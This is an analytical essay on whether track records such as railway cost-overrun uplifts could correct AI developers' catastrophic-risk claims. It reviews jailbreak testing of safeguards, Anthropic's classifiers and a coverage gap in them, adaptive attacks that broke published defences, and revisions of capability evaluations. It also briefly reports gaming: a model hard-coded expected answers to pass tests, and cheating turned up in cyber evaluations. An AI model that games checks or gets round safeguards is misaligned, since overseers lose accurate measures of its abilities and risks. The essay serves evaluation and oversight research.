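# Which track record could be used to correct AI developers' risk claims?

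## How past cost overruns become a correction, and what an AI equivalent would need

Companies that build advanced AI publish assessments of how dangerous their systems are. Some concern catastrophic risk, meaning the chance of harm on the scale of mass deaths or a lasting loss of human control. A risk claim is a developer's statement, in words or numbers, of how likely its AI is to cause or allow serious harm. These companies know their systems better than anyone else does, but they also profit from releasing them.

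Governments have a similar problem with large construction projects. The people who estimate the cost of a railway are often the people who want to build it, and their estimates are too low so regularly that the British government adds a percentage, called an uplift, to correct them before deciding whether to pay. (In AI safety, "uplift" often means the help a model gives an attacker.) Analysts calculate the uplift from a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the present one to predict the error in its estimate. They call this reference class forecasting.

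Nobody can assemble the obvious reference class for AI, because no AI catastrophe has happened. A regulator could instead have a proxy record of claims about something other than catastrophe. For example, a developer may have announced that a safeguard would hold, and testers may since have found out whether it did.

### From finished railways to an uplift

The British uplifts date from 2004, when the Department for Transport hired the planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg, together with the consultancy COWI, to work them out. For rail, Flyvbjerg (2004), in *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning*, used 46 finished projects from Europe and North America, only three of them British. The method goes like this:

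1. Collect finished projects of the same kind. The class has to be broad enough for statistics and narrow enough for a fair comparison.
2. For each project, divide the final cost by the cost estimated when the government decided to build, leaving out inflation, and subtract one. A line estimated at £100 million that cost £140 million has an overrun of 40%.
3. Put the overruns in order, smallest to largest.
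4. Choose a tolerable chance of going over budget, and read off the overrun at that point in the list.

For rail, a funder who can live with a 50% chance of going over budget adds 40% to the estimate. Four-fifths of the projects overran by 57% or less, so a funder who wants 80% confidence adds 57%. For 90% confidence the uplift is 68%. A metro estimated at £300 million therefore gets a budget of £420 million at the 50% level and £471 million at the 80% level. (The guidance prints £504 million for the second budget, and Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, repeats it. This is a slip: £504 million is what the 68% uplift gives.)

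The method might appeal to a regulator of AI because it can correct an estimate without finding a mistake in it. Its first recorded use was on a planned Edinburgh tram line in October 2004. The promoters had a base cost of £255 million and had already added 25% for contingency and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. The Scottish Parliament's reviewers, from the engineering firm Arup, multiplied the base cost by 1.57 to reflect how similar estimates had turned out, and got £400 million. As Flyvbjerg tells it, they did this even though they thought the promoters had prepared the estimate rigorously.

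The uplift depends on which past projects are on the list. Flyvbjerg used whatever projects had usable data, suspected that managers with bad records had withheld theirs, and concluded that the uplifts were probably too low. The number of projects also matters. The UK government's *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020) uses 355 rail projects and gives an uplift of 19% at the 50% level, less than half the old figure, and 60% at the 80% level.

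Still, railways suit the method unusually well. Each project has a dated cost estimate and a final cost, which the accounts show once the line opens. There are dozens of projects, run by different authorities in eight countries. An authority asking for money today is in much the same position as earlier applicants, because it wants the project and wants someone else to approve it.

### Honest optimism and deliberate understatement

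Flyvbjerg found an average cost overrun of about 45% for rail, and no improvement in cost forecasts over 70 years. If bad data or crude models were the cause, the errors would scatter around zero and shrink as forecasters got better tools. The remaining explanations are optimism bias, where estimators sincerely expect things to go better than experience warrants, and strategic misrepresentation, where they knowingly give a low figure to win approval. Flyvbjerg calls the first self-deception and the second lying, and expects to find both at once in big projects. When his team interviewed British transport planners for the 2004 guidance, most attributed the overoptimistic applications to routine more than to any intent to cheat.

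An uplift based on past outcomes corrects for both honest error and deliberate understatement, and nobody has to decide which one occurred. An honest estimator has no reason to resist the correction and goes on estimating as before, so the record stays valid. But an estimator who understates on purpose can anticipate a 57% uplift and lower the estimate further to offset it. Flyvbjerg thinks the method has little potential on its own in that case, and wants independent review, penalties for consistently misleading forecasts, and forecasters who bear the full risk of being wrong.

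Both causes are plausible for AI developers. *Cognitive Biases Contributing to AI X-risk*, an excerpt from a 2018 draft, raises the possibility that developers are sincerely too optimistic about the safety of their own systems relative to other people's. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes the founders of frontier AI companies as overconfident. It adds that experience may not correct this, because companies can quickly calibrate on frequent harms but not on rare catastrophes. Developers also have a motive to understate risk deliberately when a reassuring assessment helps get a product released. None of this measures the size of developers' errors or establishes their direction in a given case, so a regulator looking for an uplift may find that some developers have overestimated the risk.

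### What AI developers' claims lack

The larger difficulty is that no catastrophe has yet occurred to check the claims against, and a clean record so far is weak evidence that a risk claim is accurate. Suppose a developer puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 a year when it is really 1 in 100. There would still be a 97% chance of three years without a catastrophe, after which the developer's estimate would seem correct.

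An uplift also needs a numerical estimate to correct, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, rates four kinds of catastrophic risk in words. Anthropic rated both sabotage by its own models and help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". It rated the risk from automated research "very low" and that from novel chemical and biological weapons "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". Readers can check the long arguments behind these ratings, but they can't apply a correction factor such as 1.57 to a phrase. A threefold uplift gives 3 in 1,000 if "very low" means 1 in 1,000, but if it means 1 in a million, the result is 3 in a million, which a regulator might well tolerate.

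A verbal risk rating can also stay the same when the risk rises. In a pilot report from October 2025, Anthropic called the sabotage risk from its model Claude Opus 4 very low. In April 2026, it assessed the much more capable Claude Mythos Preview and found the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment (harm from a model acting against its developer's intentions) to "low" only in August, citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but changed the rating to reflect uncertainty. This is a kind of correction, and to Anthropic's credit it goes in the cautious direction.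 But it changes the rating by only one word, and it is based on the company's judgement of its own case rather than a tally of earlier errors.

Even numerical risk claims would be harder to correct than cost estimates, because a single outcome reveals less about a probability than about a cost. One finished railway gives a ratio of actual to estimated cost, say 1.4, but a claim that a safeguard has a 2% chance of failing can be compared only with whether it failed. Calculating a ratio takes many such claims. If developers make a hundred of them and six safeguards fail where two should have, the claims understated the risk about threefold. Forecasters call the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies calibration, and measuring it for small probabilities takes a lot of cases. With 30 claims of 1% each and a true failure rate of 3%, there is a 40% chance of seeing no failures,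 whereas 30 finished railways would be plenty to estimate a typical cost overrun.

No one seems to have published an uplift for AI developers' risk claims. A brief search of preprints and the wider web found none, though it did find some related ideas. The closest official one is in the EU's code for general-purpose AI. According to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the code calls for a risk assessment before release, with a safety margin that must account for earlier gaps in model evaluations. This margin resembles an uplift, but the developer works it out while assessing its own model, whereas an uplift would be a percentage that a regulator reads off a list of other people's errors.

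Other related work either corrects something else or offers no correction. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, combined many reference classes, giving some less weight by intuition, to estimate the risk of a major AI disaster directly. The result is an alternative to the developer's estimate and doesn't measure how wrong developers tend to be. A forum post, *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, does offer a numerical correction, a downward one. When people rank many threats using noisy estimates, the top threat probably ranks first partly through error, and in the post's simulation the top estimate was too high by a median factor of more than 50,000. The post describes this figure as highly uncertain. It comes from assumed inputs rather than a record of past claims, and it concerns researchers who rank threats to humanity, whose incentives differ from those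 of a company with a product to release. Some critics would call the whole search misguided. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that human extinction from AI has no reference class.

### Splitting the estimate into factors

That objection has most force against scoring the whole estimate at once. But an estimate of catastrophic risk has parts, and some of the parts have come up against reality many times. A simple split looks like this:

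chance of catastrophe = (chance that the model is capable enough) × (chance that the safeguards fail, if it is) × (chance that someone tries, or the model acts, and catastrophe follows, if both of those hold)

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help or taking dangerous action. The split roughly follows how developers already argue. For each risk, Anthropic, for example, discusses threats, model capabilities and mitigations under separate headings.

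Suppose, for illustration, that the three factors are 0.5, 0.02 and 0.001, which makes the overall risk 1 in 100,000. If a record of past safeguard claims shows that safeguards fail five times as often as developers expect, the second factor becomes 0.1 and the overall risk 1 in 20,000. This correction is useful to the regulator and doesn't require observing a catastrophe. But it is only partial, because the third factor is still the developer's own guess. If that guess is off by a factor of a hundred, so is the corrected figure.

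Because no factor can exceed 1, an uplift can raise an already high factor only so far. The 0.5 for capability, for example, can at most double. The errors in different factors may also be correlated. A model that turns out more capable than its developer thought may also be better at getting round its safeguards, and a failure rate estimated from weaker models would then be too low for it.

Four kinds of record might supply corrections for the factors.

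| Proxy record | Factor it bears on | What a too-favourable claim looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Capability assessments made at release | The model is capable enough | The developer places a model below a capability threshold (a level of dangerous ability at which it has said it will add protections), and later testing finds the ability |
| Claims about safeguards | The safeguards fail | Testers get past a safeguard that the developer had described as robust |
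| Safety commitments | The safeguards fail, indirectly | A protection that the estimate took for granted arrives late or never |
| Risk reports checked by outsiders | All three | A reviewer or an incident contradicts part of the developer's argument |

The third factor comes off badly. Only the risk reports touch it, and they do so mainly through argument about who might attempt what.

### Five tests for a stand-in record

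The railway case suggests what to ask of each record before drawing a correction from it.

1. *Is there a dated claim?* The developer must have committed to something definite before anyone knew the answer. "We take safety seriously" can't turn out false. A claim pieced together after the event is also suspect, since hindsight will have helped to choose the wording.

2. *Is the outcome known?* A resolved claim is a dated claim whose truth a test, an event or a review later settled. Those three don't settle things equally well. When METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's sabotage assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, it agreed with "very low but not negligible" while finding several of the supporting claims weak. That is an informed second opinion. It is much less than the closing accounts of a railway.

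3. *Are the estimators and their incentives the same?* Errors made by academics, or by a developer with nothing riding on the answer, may not carry over to a company deciding whether to release its best model. Flyvbjerg would let project managers use a smaller uplift only if they had evidence of estimating significantly better than their colleagues, and a regulator could put the same burden on a developer who says that its new claims deserve more trust than the old ones.

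4. *How strong is the link to catastrophe?* A record can be long and clean and still concern failures that have little to do with mass deaths. The split into factors gives a first answer, by showing where in the estimate an error would enter. A regulator could then express the strength of the link as a relevance weight, a number from 0 to 1 for how much a proxy case counts beside a case of the real thing. People disagree about how to set such a number, much as they disagree about which reference class to choose.

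5. *How many independent cases are there?* Flyvbjerg asks for at least 10 projects as a rule, and the UK government update treats 20 to 30 as robust, both for costs, where every case yields a ratio. A count of AI claims can mislead badly on this point. If one developer protects ten models with the same safeguard and one technique defeats it on all ten, the record has ten entries and not much more than one case's worth of information. Statisticians call the number of independent cases that would carry the same information the effective sample size, and with only a handful of frontier developers it may be far smaller than the list of claims suggests.

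## Claims that safeguards hold, and what later testing found

For years AI developers could argue that their models weren't capable enough to help anyone cause a catastrophe. In May 2025 Anthropic found that it could no longer rule out that a new model, Claude Opus 4, needed stronger protections because it might help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Within a few months OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had also said that their best models might have dangerous biological abilities. Once a developer concedes this, a low estimate of catastrophic risk has to rely on the safeguards being unlikely to fail.

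In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that its best models might already be able to significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons. It still rated the risk as very low, mainly because of its classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous ones. OpenAI made a similar argument for GPT-5.6, writing that severe harm takes a chain of successful steps and that its safeguards put barriers along the whole chain.

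Testers check such claims by posing as attackers and looking for jailbreaks, techniques that get a model to give answers its developer's rules forbid. They look above all for a universal jailbreak, which works across many kinds of harmful request. Anthropic expects that a novice trying to make a biological weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a jailbreak that works once would help them much less than one that keeps working.

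### Absolute and graded claims

A developer's claim that nobody can get past a safeguard is absolute, so one success refutes it. A graded claim gives a figure for how hard the safeguard is to get past, such as hours of expert effort, dollars spent or the share of attacks that succeed. A regulator scores a graded claim by comparing its figure with what testers later measure.

The same data can look very different on the two scales. The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* reports that nearly 2,000 people launched 1.8 million attacks on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) in a public competition in the spring of 2025. More than 62,000 attacks succeeded and every system failed at least once, so an absolute claim that any of them was secure would have been false. About 97% of the attacks failed, but if each attempt independently has a 3.4% chance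 of success, an attacker who makes a hundred attempts has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once.

"No universal jailbreak found" describes a past search, so a later discovery doesn't make it false. To score the claim, a regulator has to turn it into a prediction. Suppose testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant rate of *r* per hour. The chance of finding none in *T* hours is then e^(−*rT*), which drops to 5% when *r* is about 3/*T*. So 3,000 hours without finding one are good evidence that the rate is below one per 1,000 hours, and the next few thousand hours of testing can confirm or contradict that. The constant rate is a crude assumption, since attackers learn from each other and someone with a new idea may find a jailbreak in an afternoon.

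Graded claims can also be too narrow to be much use. In June 2026, days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the US government shut down access to the model over what AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* calls an alleged narrow jailbreak in cybersecurity. Anthropic brought the model back with an updated classifier that it said blocks that exploit in over 99% of cases, according to CybersecAsia's *New AI jailbreak techniques expose limits of safety defenses, prompt industry response*. The figure is precise and easy to test, but it concerns an attack that Anthropic already knew about, and a regulator would care more about the next one.

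Jailbreaks also differ in how much harm they allow. After restoring Fable 5, Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks in cybersecurity, with five levels from "informational" to "critical". The level depends on how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily they can turn it into an attack, and how easily they can find it. In one of Anthropic's examples, a jailbreak leads a model to a famous software flaw. This would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, but it rates zero today because every scanner detects it. Anyone who scores old claims on such a scale therefore has to compare each jailbreak with the tools attackers had at the time.

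### The UK AI Security Institute's results

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested leading models since November 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, contains the best-known result on safeguards. AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it tested, and the answers it extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. The report doesn't give the number of systems whose safeguards were tested. AISI had studied more than 30 systems in all, but it may have tested only the capabilities of some of them.

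AISI also found that safeguards were improving. Its most quoted figure is a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, based on one measurement of each. The earlier model took 10 minutes because an attack that was already public worked on it, while the later one took more than seven hours and required a new attack. The ratio therefore compares finding a known attack with developing a new one, so a regulator shouldn't read it as a rate of progress.

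Xander Davies of AISI, in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), calls attack time a "pretty rough metric" and shows how much it varies. One model's safeguards took about five hours to break for requests related to biological weapons and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. For the same kind of request, the safeguards on recent models from different developers took between 30 minutes and five hours to break. So a claim that a model's safeguards are robust means little unless the developer specifies which requests they are robust against. Models whose weights anyone can download did much worse, because users can remove the safeguards.

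Safeguards also don't improve automatically as models become more capable. In data from a public attack competition, AISI found that scores on a capability test accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted attack. Resistance depended mostly on how much effort the developer had put into defences. A developer can cut that effort from one model to the next, so a good record on an old model doesn't guarantee that its successor will resist attack as well.

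The results from 2026 continue the pattern. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) describes the model's safeguards as the company's strongest. AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked. OpenAI's claim may well be true despite the jailbreak, because it only compares these safeguards with those of earlier OpenAI models, so this result alone doesn't make it a failed claim.

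For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported more than 700,000 hours of computing time on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. That figure measures effort and is little guide to how long the safeguards will last. In July the research organisation FAR.AI estimated what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak four leading models reliably for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 held, with no universal jailbreak found below about $14,000, while the cost for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro was under $300 each. Yet AI Frontiers describes a universal jailbreak that got help with cyberattacks out of GPT-5.6 Sol. The two results are compatible because $14,000 is only a lower limit on the cost, but an absolute score would have to count one of them as wrong.

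### Anthropic's classifiers from 2025 to 2026

The safeguard with the longest public history is probably Anthropic's. *Constitutional Classifiers*, published in January 2025, reported that in an estimated 3,000 hours of attacks on an early version, nobody had found a universal jailbreak that extracted as much detail as an unprotected model would give on most of the test questions. The next month Anthropic invited the public to attack an updated version, which refused fewer harmless requests. Human attackers spent over 3,700 hours on it and found one fully successful attack, by AISI's account.

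The January result held for a few weeks as an absolute claim, but it did rather well as a claim about how often attacks succeed. If 3,000 hours without a success imply a rate of at most one per 1,000 hours, then testers should have had no more than three or four successes in 3,700 hours, and they had one. This is a single observation, on a changed system with different attackers, so it shows only that the claim passed its first test.

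When Anthropic put classifiers on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it also made a numerical forecast, which few developers do. It expected highly effective universal jailbreaks that anyone could find with a web search to be available on one day in five to ten, or less. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that it knew of no such jailbreak at any time since the launch. If that is right, the forecast was, if anything, too pessimistic, and a regulator who raised the risk estimate would have made it less accurate. However, because the forecast included "or less", no low number could have contradicted it, and Anthropic both made the forecast and looked for the public jailbreaks.

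In the same report, Anthropic said that fixing the jailbreaks it learned of privately had taken longer than it had hoped. Its expectation had been too optimistic, but it did not say how much longer the fixes took, so nobody can measure the error.

Anthropic repeatedly changed the classifiers to make them harder to beat and cheaper to run, and generally tested large changes by paying outsiders to attack them. More than a hundred people a month took part in its standing programme, which offers up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak. In January 2026 the company described a version that was much cheaper to run. More than 1,700 hours of attacks on it had produced no jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. The following month AISI announced an automated method for developing universal jailbreaks, which it believed was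 the first automated attack to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers. Thousands of hours of human effort had given little warning of this, as one would expect if finding jailbreaks depends more on new ideas than on hours spent.

What testing finds also depends on who does it. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, concludes from the company's August report that AISI is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other channels. If so, a month in which the company's own programme finds few or no new jailbreaks is weak evidence that its safeguards are sound.

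The largest known failure of these safeguards was a gap in coverage, not a jailbreak. From May 2025 until April 2026, The Next Web reports, the classifiers that guard against biological weapons didn't run on traffic from contractors hired to give feedback on the models. Mowshowitz puts the scale at roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. Anthropic's February report, written during this period, listed the users it exempted from the classifiers: up to 10,000 at a life sciences company, people with US security clearances on government networks, and a few hundred others. The list didn't include the contractors. In a footnote, Anthropic said that a period with its output classifiers down would be somewhat worse than one with a universal jailbreak available, and that it expected such outages to be rare.

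This doesn't quite refute the footnote, which was about an outage for all users, and contractors are a less worrying group than the general public. I would still count the February list as a claim that turned out wrong in the favourable direction. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's main worry is that other gaps like this one exist. Even skilled testers can't find such gaps by attacking a safeguard that is switched on, so a failure rate based only on jailbreaks would be too low.

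### Thirteen defences and then twelve

Researchers who publish defences against attacks on AI systems have a much worse record. In 2020, Florian Tramèr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues overcame all thirteen of the recent defences they tested, most of them for image recognition (*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*). In October 2025, Milad Nasr, Carlini and colleagues overcame all twelve of the language model defences they tested (*The Attacker Moves Second*). Most of the twelve had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

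These are close to ideal as resolved claims because the defenders published a figure, someone else later measured the same thing, and the two results were far apart. A common reason for the gap is that defenders test against known attacks, whereas a real attacker studies the defence and adapts. But the inventors of the thirteen earlier defences had tried to tailor attacks to their own work, and later testing still refuted their claims.

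But neither study tested a random sample of defences. Tramèr and colleagues chose their thirteen partly for what readers could learn from seeing them broken. The selection probably overstates how often defences fail, because a researcher has little reason to write up a defence that held. Flyvbjerg suspected the opposite bias in his list of railways, with the worst ones missing. The two studies also share an author, and defences broken by the same few experts aren't fully independent cases.

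The defences were also mostly academic methods rather than deployed systems. An academic who overstates a defence gains a publication, while a company may gain a product launch, so both are rewarded for optimism but in different ways. A company can also patch its safeguards and ban users after release, which isn't possible with a published method. Anthropic's 2025 claim was already based on thousands of hours of attacks by people who could adapt. I don't think a regulator should put that claim in the same reference class as a near-zero figure from a fixed list of attacks.

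### How well this record can stand in for catastrophe

Outcomes are easier to establish for safeguard claims than for other risk claims. If a tester extracts forbidden answers, the safeguard has clearly failed, without a panel of reviewers having to judge it. But a failed attack doesn't show that the safeguard holds, because the attacker may have given up too early.

Results from safeguard testing are much harder to tie to a dated claim. AISI doesn't name the models or companies behind the results in its trends report, so outsiders can't match its finding about "every system" to what each developer had said. Some tests also come before the claim. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how American and British government testers attacked several versions of the company's classifiers before release. A weakness that they found and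 Anthropic fixed at that stage isn't an error in the claim Anthropic made at launch.

Tests of deployed models are about as good a match on incentives as a regulator could hope for, because they involve the same companies whose estimates need correcting. But they provide fewer independent cases than the number of attacks suggests. Developers reuse safeguards from model to model, and Anthropic notes that many jailbreaks exploit overlapping weaknesses. The 62,000 successful attacks in the 2025 competition may contain less information about the next developer's claim than 46 railways did about the next railway.

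These tests are only partial evidence about catastrophic risk. A bypass is direct evidence about how likely safeguards are to fail, but AISI cautions that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, because its answers may be inaccurate or too hard for a novice to use. Nearly all of these tests also concern people misusing a model. Safeguards against a model acting on its own, such as monitors that watch what it does, have a much shorter track record. In November 2026 AISI published a case study of how one component of an evaluation can undermine claims that such monitors are reliable.

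The finding that every system failed is the least useful part of the record for correcting risk claims. In the illustrative estimate of 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.001, or 1 in 100,000, assuming that every safeguard fails changes the 0.02 to 1 and raises the risk to 1 in 2,000. Every developer who had claimed 0.02 would get the same fiftyfold increase, whether its safeguards took 10 minutes or seven hours to break. The increase would also be too large, because AISI's experts can do things that most would-be attackers can't.

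In FAR.AI's test, the hours and dollars needed to bypass safeguards differed between developers by a factor of more than a hundred. For a regulator to use these measures, a developer would have to say before release how much effort it expects a bypass to take, for a stated kind of request and level of skill. An outside tester would then measure the actual effort.

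## Capability assessments made at release, and how they were revised

Before release, developers judge whether a model is capable enough to be dangerous, since safeguards matter only if it is. This judgement is the first factor in the split estimate of catastrophic risk. It often rests on published test scores, some of which have changed a lot when other people repeated the tests.

### From test scores to a verdict

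Nobody can directly test whether a model would help someone kill thousands of people, so testers give it tasks that a dangerous model should be able to do and take failure as a sign that it isn't dangerous. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, was assessed this way.

A model would meet Anthropic's capability threshold for AI research if it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, or otherwise speed up AI development dramatically. Anthropic reasoned that a model can't be at that level if it fails at a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. It chose 42 real software problems, set a pass mark of 50%, and ran the model on them repeatedly. The model solved 23% on average, which Anthropic took as evidence that it was below the threshold.

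A model's score depends partly on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out its full ability. They refine the prompts and give the model tools such as a command line. For its cybersecurity tests, Anthropic also used a version of the model without the usual training to refuse, because a refusal can hide an ability.

The result of an assessment also depends on how many attempts the model gets. On another of Anthropic's tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in 4 trials out of 30, or 13%, against a pass mark of 20%. If the trials are independent, someone who runs the model ten times has a 76% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.867¹⁰). The 76% figure is fairer when the user can easily recognise a success. A hacker sees at once that a program has crashed, but a novice in a laboratory may need weeks to learn that an experiment failed. The forum post *New website analyzing AI companies' model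 evals* points out that Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded once in ten tries.

Some tests can give inconclusive scores. On a 13-part virology task, Anthropic treated a score below 50% as ruling out dangerous ability and a score above 80% as pointing to it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 69.7%, between the two thresholds. Anthropic weighed this score against its other results and the opinions of experts who had put questions to the model, and decided that the model didn't need stronger protections.

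Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) describes alert thresholds set well below the dangerous levels, so that if a model stays below them, its successor is unlikely to reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, but Google judged that it hadn't reached the dangerous level.

These assessments assume that a model fails a task because it lacks the ability. If it fails because nobody gave it a debugger, it looks safer than it is. If the tasks are easier than the real work they represent, the assessment overstates the risk. Anthropic acknowledged that even high scores on its research tasks wouldn't necessarily show that a model could greatly speed up AI research.

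### Scores that rose when someone repeated the test

In April 2024 Meta published *CYBERSECEVAL 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024), a set of cybersecurity tests for language models. In some of the tests, a model had to find and exploit memory errors in small programs. No model did well, and the Meta team concluded that language models weren't likely to disrupt cyber attack and defence "in their present states".

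Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, ran the same tests differently. Meta had given each model a whole source file and asked for an answer without any reasoning. Glazunov and Brand let the models reason at length, browse the code, run Python scripts and use a debugger. On one group of tests, buffer overflow, the top score rose from 0.05 to 1.00.

Their results for GPT-4 Turbo, the OpenAI model with the top score, show roughly where the gain came from:

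| Method | One attempt | Ten attempts | Twenty attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's format | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| With tools and room to reason | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Extra attempts helped, but tools and reasoning helped much more. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo reached only 0.21 with the same tools and twenty attempts, so a correction based on one model may not work for the next. Glazunov and Brand also raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's score from 0.26 to 0.72 by adding one sentence that told it to find a vulnerability and exploit it.

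Some of the improvement came from a flaw in the tests rather than real ability. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.76 on a harder group of tests, but Glazunov and Brand noticed that some of the problems had an unintended easy solution. When they removed it, the score fell to 0.55.

The Meta team was wrong about the scores, and its test couldn't support its conclusion about danger. The conclusion was still defensible, at least at first. Glazunov and Brand thought AI tools needed substantial progress before they could matter to the daily work of security researchers. According to *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, Meta used the same method in its next set of tests and listed the lack of tools as a limitation.

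The conclusion didn't hold for long. Willison's *From Naptime to Big Sleep* describes how, months later, Project Zero used a system built around Gemini 1.5 Pro to find an unreported flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. The same model had scored 0.01 in Meta's format. Google's project has since listed more than 70 flaws in real software, according to Irregular's *The Rise of Autonomous Vulnerability Research Capabilities in LLMs*, though newer models probably account for some of them.

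The other two early cases involve RE-Bench, a set of machine learning problems from METR that each take skilled people several hours. A score of 0 means no improvement on a basic solution supplied with the problem, and 1 means matching an expert's solution. On four of the problems, Anthropic measured 0.24 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For the previous model, an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic measured 0.21, but METR had already measured 0.51, according to *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*. The gap between Anthropic's and METR's scores for the older model was ten times the gap between Anthropic's scores for the two models.

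Anthropic wrote that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's because of differences in infrastructure. The forum post's author suspects poor elicitation but admits not having investigated how METR calculated its figure, so some of the gap may come from that calculation. The higher figure didn't overturn Anthropic's verdict, because it was still only half of expert level and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had also missed the pass marks on the software tests.

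Most of the third revision seems to come from a change in how the score was calculated. Google originally gave Gemini 2.5 Pro an average RE-Bench score of about 0.15. On 9 May 2025 it published a corrected card that raised the same model's score almost fivefold, to 0.73, "recalculated using METR’s methodology". Under METR's method, a model has a fixed total working time, can make several attempts within it, and is scored on the best one.

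Google kept its verdict that the model hadn't reached either of its danger levels for AI research, and kept the same argument for it. In the corrected card, Google still puts the model at roughly 10–30% of human expert performance and cites its poor median performance as a reason to rule out one of the levels. A reader can't tell whether anyone at Google reconsidered the verdict after the score changed. One possible defence is that Google had set its alert threshold above human performance, since it expected AI to match people especially early on short, self-contained problems. Google explained this the next month, but the May card doesn't mention it.

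### Better tools, larger budgets and cheating

A score can also be right on release day and too low six months later, because other people build software that gets more out of the same model. AISI compared models that had only basic tools with the best systems outsiders had built around them. The outside systems' advantage on a standard software test peaked in late 2024, when they raised the average success rate by almost 40%. Historically, even the newest model with basic tools did worse than the best system built on the previous generation. The gap has narrowed recently, but AISI can't tell whether tools now matter less or the test has become too easy.

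Whether such a gain counts against the developer depends on how the claim was worded. A claim that the model failed the developer's tests remains true, but a claim that it can't help with serious cyberattacks turns out to be false if someone later gets it to help, even with tools that didn't exist at release. A regulator would care about the second claim, because a developer can't easily recall a model whose weights anyone can download.

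In 2026 AISI reported that standard evaluations limit how much computation an AI agent may use, and that raising the limit changes the agent's measured ability, the difficulty of the tasks it can solve and the apparent speed of AI progress. With the security company Irregular, AISI also found that testers need large budgets to see what recent models can do in cybersecurity. A failed test may therefore mean only that the model ran out of budget, and an attacker with more money could get further with the same model.

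Cheating has the opposite effect, because a model that finds a shortcut to the answer can get credit for a skill it hasn't used. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. In an early example from Anthropic's assessment of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model made a program seven times faster, broke it with further changes, and then hard-coded the expected answers to pass the tests. A tester who looks only at the final score can easily miss such cheating.

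Recent models are also becoming too capable for existing tests to measure precisely. METR measures tasks by how long they take people, and estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time. Most of the tasks behind its original estimates took people eight hours or less, and METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) describes a new version meant to measure more capable models. Understanding AI reports that METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 still ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks. Two estimates could differ tenfold and both fall inside that range, so METR couldn't have shown either to be wrong.

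This may be one reason clear revisions from late 2025 and 2026 are scarce. Another is that outsiders often can't repeat the tests. Anthropic's 2026 assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, used an internal suite of research tasks. Even when tests are public, outsiders rarely know enough about the conditions to repeat them. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) finds that none of the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a detailed list of elicitation conditions, though they were among the most detailed reports of that spring. A 2026 dispute about how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research arose only because a reviewer had access to the company's internal data.

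### Claude Opus 4 and errors on the side of caution

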